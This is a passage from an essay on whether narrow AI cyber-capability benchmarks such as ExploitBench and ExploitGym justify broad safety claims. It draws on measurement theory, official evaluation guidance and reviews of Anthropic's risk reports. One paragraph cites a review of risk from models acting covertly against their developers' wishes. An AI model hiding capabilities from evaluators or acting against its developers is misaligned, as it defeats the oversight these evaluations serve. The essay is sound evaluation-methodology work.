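A strong general factor also leaves room for individual exceptions. If a component explains 79.4% of the variance, predictions based on a model's exact general ability would still miss a typical benchmark score by about 0.45 standard deviations (the square root of the unexplained 0.206). An attacker can look for the exceptions. If a model's deviations on ten attack surfaces were independent and followed bell curves, the model would perform, on average, about 0.7 standard deviations better on its best surface than its general ability predicts. The 79.4% comes from ordinary benchmarks, so the share of variance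 explained across attack surfaces could be larger or smaller.

A model's measured level on a suite also depends on how the evaluator runs it. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task, to keep results comparable over time. Under that limit, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The institute says results under this limit understate what models can do. On its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably still improve beyond that.

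Without the limit, the best models succeed so often on the narrow suite that UK AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time even with the limit, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. METR's suite has also become too easy, and METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In a METR (2026) note on the method's limits, one of its main authors considers the long-run slope more important than any model's exact horizon.

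Combining many benchmarks into one index doesn't solve the problem either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the sizes of the steps come from the statistical model. An index can show that a new AI model is well ahead of an old one without showing whether the new one can maintain access to a defended network.

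Early thermometer makers solved a similar problem by marking their scales at fixed points, such as the melting point of ice. UK AISI has no such fixed point for cyber capability, and says that its time horizons can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold or how well its skills will work against real systems with defenders.

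## What would a suite need before its score could stand for the broad capability?

Companies and outside reviewers still have to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and they often conclude that a model is safe because it can't do enough harm. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any domain. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but considered the evidence inadequate.

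Part of that evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the framing poor and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research before it could automate all of it, an omission that in Messick's terms is construct underrepresentation.

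METR agreed with Anthropic because of evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key domain. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The public record covers many more kinds of work than a test suite can, but a company doesn't have that record when it is deciding whether to release a model.

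In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different danger, from models that act against their developers' wishes, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was again that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or training. The section they reviewed, from Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), begins by claiming that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation it lists is that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

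An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a capability can also go out of date quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's July models posed low risk but might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that AI R&D capabilities were getting harder to measure.

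### What official guidance asks for

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is accurate in the test setting, and externally valid if it can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A company may show external validity by documenting the test environment, its diversity and how it differs from the real world.

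Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed the same three standards, along with a fourth, portability, when no standards existed for such evaluations. The Code's version sets no minimum for diversity. A company that tests only V8 could describe its setup thoroughly and list everything it left out. Readers would know the test's limits but have no evidence that the score carries over to other software.

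A narrow score can also affect how much testing a model gets. Under the Code, a company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three conditions hold. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and there must be no other reason to think the risk has grown. Such a model doesn't need independent external evaluators.

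Suppose one company had built both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, accepted Mythos Preview as its reference model, and used ExploitGym's V8 flaws as its only cyber benchmark. GPT-5.5 would have met the benchmark condition because it scored 14.6% against Mythos Preview's 20.5%, even though it exploited ten more kernel flaws. The benchmark would not have revealed the problem, though the other conditions or the wide safety margin that the Code requires might have.

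American guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide from CAISI, part of NIST, the US standards agency. The guide begins with defining an evaluation's objectives and choosing benchmarks to suit them, and NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST used statistical models to estimate the "generalized accuracy" of 22 language models on three benchmarks and to split the variation in results by source. This approach can show how well a score holds for more questions of the same kind, but if the data contain only one platform, platform is a hidden facet and its effect on scores can't be estimated.

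NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, published a best-practice guide in July that does not cover how to build evaluations or interpret their results. The network also left agentic evaluations to other guides, although it considers many of the practices relevant to them. ExploitBench and The Last Ones are both agentic evaluations.

### From a run to a decision

Michael Kane's argument-based approach, which Shepard recommended for deciding what to check first, divides the path from a performance to a decision into four inferences. In a driving test, *scoring* turns what the examiner sees into marks. *Generalization* extends those marks to what the learner would get on another day, with another examiner, on a similar route. *Extrapolation* extends the result from test drives to real driving, including motorways at night. The *decision* is whether to grant a licence.

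Each inference needs its own evidence, and extra evidence for one can't make up for a lack of evidence for another. For example, driving examiners might agree perfectly about every learner, but if they hold all their tests in an empty car park, their agreement doesn't show that the learners can drive in traffic.

The table applies Kane's four steps to ExploitBench for a hypothetical evaluator who has only this suite and wants to place Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's Tier 1.

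| Inference | From | To | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | What the model did in each run | Milestones reached | Good: an automatic checker repeats the harder challenges under several memory layouts |
| Generalization | 41 known V8 flaws | Other V8 flaws | Moderate: ten attempts at each flaw, but few flaws |
| Extrapolation | V8 flaws | Cyber operations in general | **Missing** |
| Decision | Cyber capability | Tier 1 and its safeguards | Weak: the tiers have no cut-off score |

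Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. If all the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 49% to 59%. But the model attempted each of 41 flaws ten times, so the runs are not independent samples of V8. If all ten attempts at a flaw had the same result, there would be only 41 independent observations, and the interval would widen to about 39% to 68%. The actual uncertainty lies between these two cases. Results on newer flaws may also differ, as they did for GPT-6 Astra.

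Extrapolation would require evidence from outside the suite. ExploitGym provides some evidence that V8 results carry over to ordinary C and C++ programs but not to the kernel. Neither benchmark tests adaptive persistence, which Tier 2 requires.

Anthropic had other tests, so its case was stronger than one based on a single suite. But UK AISI and CAISI based their estimate for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone. They gave it a wider confidence interval, which is sensible if the extra width reflects how much models' results vary between platforms. ExploitBench can't measure that variation because it tests only V8.

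The decision is the easiest part to fix, because a company can make it depend less on the score. Anthropic did this by adding cyber safeguards to the public version anyway.

### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues begin with the claim and work back to the evidence. They first ask whether the claim is about a *criterion*, which an evaluator can measure directly, or a construct. They then ask whether the evaluator measured what the claim is about. If not, they ask whether the inference goes straight from one measurable thing to another or passes through a construct.

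Their framework always requires evidence that a test covers the relevant content and that its results hold in the setting the claim is about. The other evidence it requires depends on the claim, as the following table shows for a V8 score.

| Claim | Type | Additional evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model can exploit V8 flaws | The criterion itself | Little, since the test measures it directly |
| The model can exploit kernel flaws | A different criterion | V8 scores predict kernel scores |
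| The model has high cyber capability | A construct | The score agrees with other hacking tests, agrees less with tests of other abilities, and combines skills in a suitable way |

Even the narrowest claim needs supporting evidence. One of their examples is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, which is a good reason to trust the content, but they may have left out some topics. Without a comparison with other multiple-choice science tests, it is also unclear how well the results generalize. For ExploitBench, the equivalent comparison would be with a second, independently collected set of V8 flaws.

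Messick places every kind of validity under construct validity, but Salaudeen and colleagues follow Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who argued in 2007 that this undervalues tests that are simply useful. If V8 scores reliably predicted kernel scores, an evaluator could use them to make that prediction without settling what "cyber capability" is or whether it exists.

This would avoid much of the dispute between Messick and Borsboom, but nobody can check whether V8 scores predict adaptive persistence until somebody builds a test of adaptive persistence. The framework is therefore most helpful to someone who has a score and wants to know what conclusions it can support. An evaluator who has to make a particular decision will probably find Kane's chain more useful, because it ends with the decision.

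### Remedies that need no new tasks

The easiest remedy is to name the score after what the builders sampled. "V8 exploitation" would describe an ExploitBench result more accurately than "overall cyber capability". But a company or government still has to make decisions about the broader capability, and a narrow label leaves the extrapolation to readers, who usually know less about the test than the evaluator does. The evaluator should therefore also state which broader conclusions the result supports.

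Reporting results separately by language and attack surface takes little extra work, because the evaluator already has them. For example, GPT-5.5's lead on the kernel doesn't show in ExploitGym's totals, and a weakness in C++ might not show in Anthropic's single figure for nine programming languages. Some of the groups will be very small, so evaluators should give counts as well as percentages. Readers will rightly trust a score of 75% less if they can see that it means 9 of 12.

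### Mapping the domain before sampling it

To sample a domain, an evaluator needs a list of what it contains. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* (version 1.1, April 2025) is one attempt at such a list. It separates *capabilities*, defined by what an attacker does, from *domains*, the environments where the attacker does it. Reconnaissance before an attack, for example, when the attacker has only public information, is very different from reconnaissance after the attacker has a foothold inside the network.

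Irregular lists five main capabilities: reconnaissance, developing malware and other tools, using tools, staying hidden, and getting into systems. These contain twelve sub-capabilities, and all 898 ExploitGym tasks fall under just one of them, exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular's four example domains are industrial systems, mobile devices, long-running operations inside a target's network, and supply chains, where the attacker tampers with software or a website that the victim uses.

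An evaluator could make a grid with the five capabilities as rows and the four domains as columns, giving 20 cells. The evaluator could cross out any combinations that are irrelevant to the claim and publish the reasons. Every remaining cell should have at least a few tasks, with more where an attack would do the most harm. Within a cell, the evaluator could choose targets at random from a list, such as the most widely installed phone apps, to avoid favoring those that are easiest to test. The published results should list any cells that remain empty.

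A map can underrepresent the construct too. Irregular warns that its list of domains is incomplete and that the domains overlap. It also leaves out planning and orchestration because they aren't specific to cybersecurity, though it says weakness in these areas commonly limits AI systems. Leaving them out is reasonable for a catalogue of cyber skills, but for Tier 2, where the model has to run a whole operation, an evaluator would need to add planning to the grid.

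In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, identified seven typical attack chains, and looked for the steps where AI could save attackers the most effort. They then built 50 challenges covering different stages of an attack. This is a good way to find out what matters to attackers now, but records of past attempts can't include an attack that becomes possible only with a more capable model.

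### A few tasks on a new platform

Even a small test on a platform outside the suite can show that an extrapolation is wrong. The evaluator should first write down the score the suite predicts, then choose a platform as different as possible from those in the suite, because a correct prediction there is stronger evidence.

In ExploitGym, 30 kernel tasks would probably have been enough for such a check to show that Mythos Preview's success rate on V8 did not hold for the kernel. The model exploited 20.5% of the V8 flaws. At that rate, it would exploit about six of 30 kernel flaws on average, and two or fewer only 4% of the time. Its actual rate on the kernel was 6.2%, at which it would exploit two or fewer about 72% of the time.

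A check on a weaker model needs more tasks. GPT-5.4 exploited 8.1% of the V8 flaws, and at that rate it would have about an 8% chance of failing on all 30 kernel flaws. The evaluator would need at least 36 tasks to bring the chance of failing them all below 5%.

In both cases the kernel result was lower than the V8 result predicted. A safety team should worry more about a platform where the model does better than expected, and a small test can miss a skill of that kind. A model with a success rate of *p* fails all of *n* independent tasks with probability

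(1 − p)ⁿ.

With ten tasks, a model that succeeds 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing them all. With 50 tasks, a model that succeeds 6% of the time has the same chance. A few failures on a web shop are therefore weak evidence for the claim that a model lacks the capability, though a few successes could be enough to refute it.

### What depth and breadth cost

Messick recognised that testers have to trade depth against breadth. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 cost about $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 for one attempt at all 898 tasks. At that price, the 30-task kernel check would cost a little over $1,000.

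Suppose an evaluator has $31,000 to spend on similar tasks. If all the tasks are on one surface and the model succeeds 20% of the time, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. Spread over ten surfaces, the same money buys about 90 tasks on each, with a margin of about 8 points per surface. Mythos Preview's success rate was 14 points lower on the kernel than on V8. Running 90 tasks on each would usually be enough to detect a difference of that size, whereas testing only one of them more precisely would not help detect it.

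A suite also needs depth, because models often need several attempts or more time to show what they can do. An evaluator who gives a model one short attempt at each task on ten surfaces may underestimate it on all ten. But repeated attempts are expensive. Ten attempts at every ExploitGym task would cost about $310,000 with GPT-5.5. One compromise is to test every surface briefly, then spend the remaining money on longer and repeated attempts where the model came closest to causing serious damage.

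These prices cover only running the model. ExploitGym could take flaws from existing archives, but for many other surfaces somebody has to build the environment first. UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy with outside experts, while GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs cost roughly $2,000 in total. Broadening a suite with tests like that means paying mostly for skilled people's time.

Evaluators also have to start building new environments early. Under the EU's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, with design, testing and analysis included, and Zero Energy took about five times that long to build. A team that waits until a model is finished can therefore test it only in environments that already exist. Companies could share the cost of building new ones, but they would have to keep the tasks out of training data.

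### Which omissions can evaluators defend?

No suite can cover every program, network and trick, so requiring full coverage would prevent anyone from ever releasing a model. Messick asked only that testers be able to defend what they leave out. For a safety decision, this means explaining why testing the missing part would be unlikely to change the decision.

An evaluator can justify leaving out a surface if results on it closely follow results on a surface in the suite, as they did for V8 and ordinary programs among ExploitGym's three strongest models with defences off. This justification weakens with each new model, because heavy training on V8 could make the two sets of results diverge. A few new tasks on the omitted surface would show whether the relationship still holds.

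Another defence is that the model can't complete a step that every route to the harm requires. If a model can't get into a network by any means, an evaluator may not need to test how well it moves around inside. But the step has to be necessary for the attacker, not just for the model. A criminal can buy a stolen password, or use one model to write the exploit and another to do the rest.

Sometimes the missing part can't affect the decision. For example, once a model has met one of OpenAI's two criteria for Critical, OpenAI doesn't need to test the other to classify the model. The same applies if a company will use its strictest safeguards whatever the result.

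Cost and convenience explain why suites contain so many memory errors and no telephone calls to a help desk, but they aren't evidence that a model is harmless on the telephone. Appealing to a general ability behind most benchmark scores doesn't justify the omission either, if the only evidence for that ability comes from tests with the same format as the suite.

The hardest omission to defend is a skill that the threshold itself mentions, such as adaptive persistence. Tests that end as soon as the model controls a program can't show that the model lacks this skill, so the company should report it as untested. METR objected when Anthropic counted one missing survey response as a "no", and treating an untested skill as absent is the same mistake on a larger scale.

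Some gaps will remain because nobody has thought of them, and no evaluator can argue that an unknown attack surface is unimportant. Outside reviewers with different experience may notice a few of these gaps before release, and reports of real attacks will reveal others afterwards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond by tightening the safeguards or withdrawing the model. A company that plans to publish the weights needs broader evidence before release, because it won't be able to take back downloaded copies.
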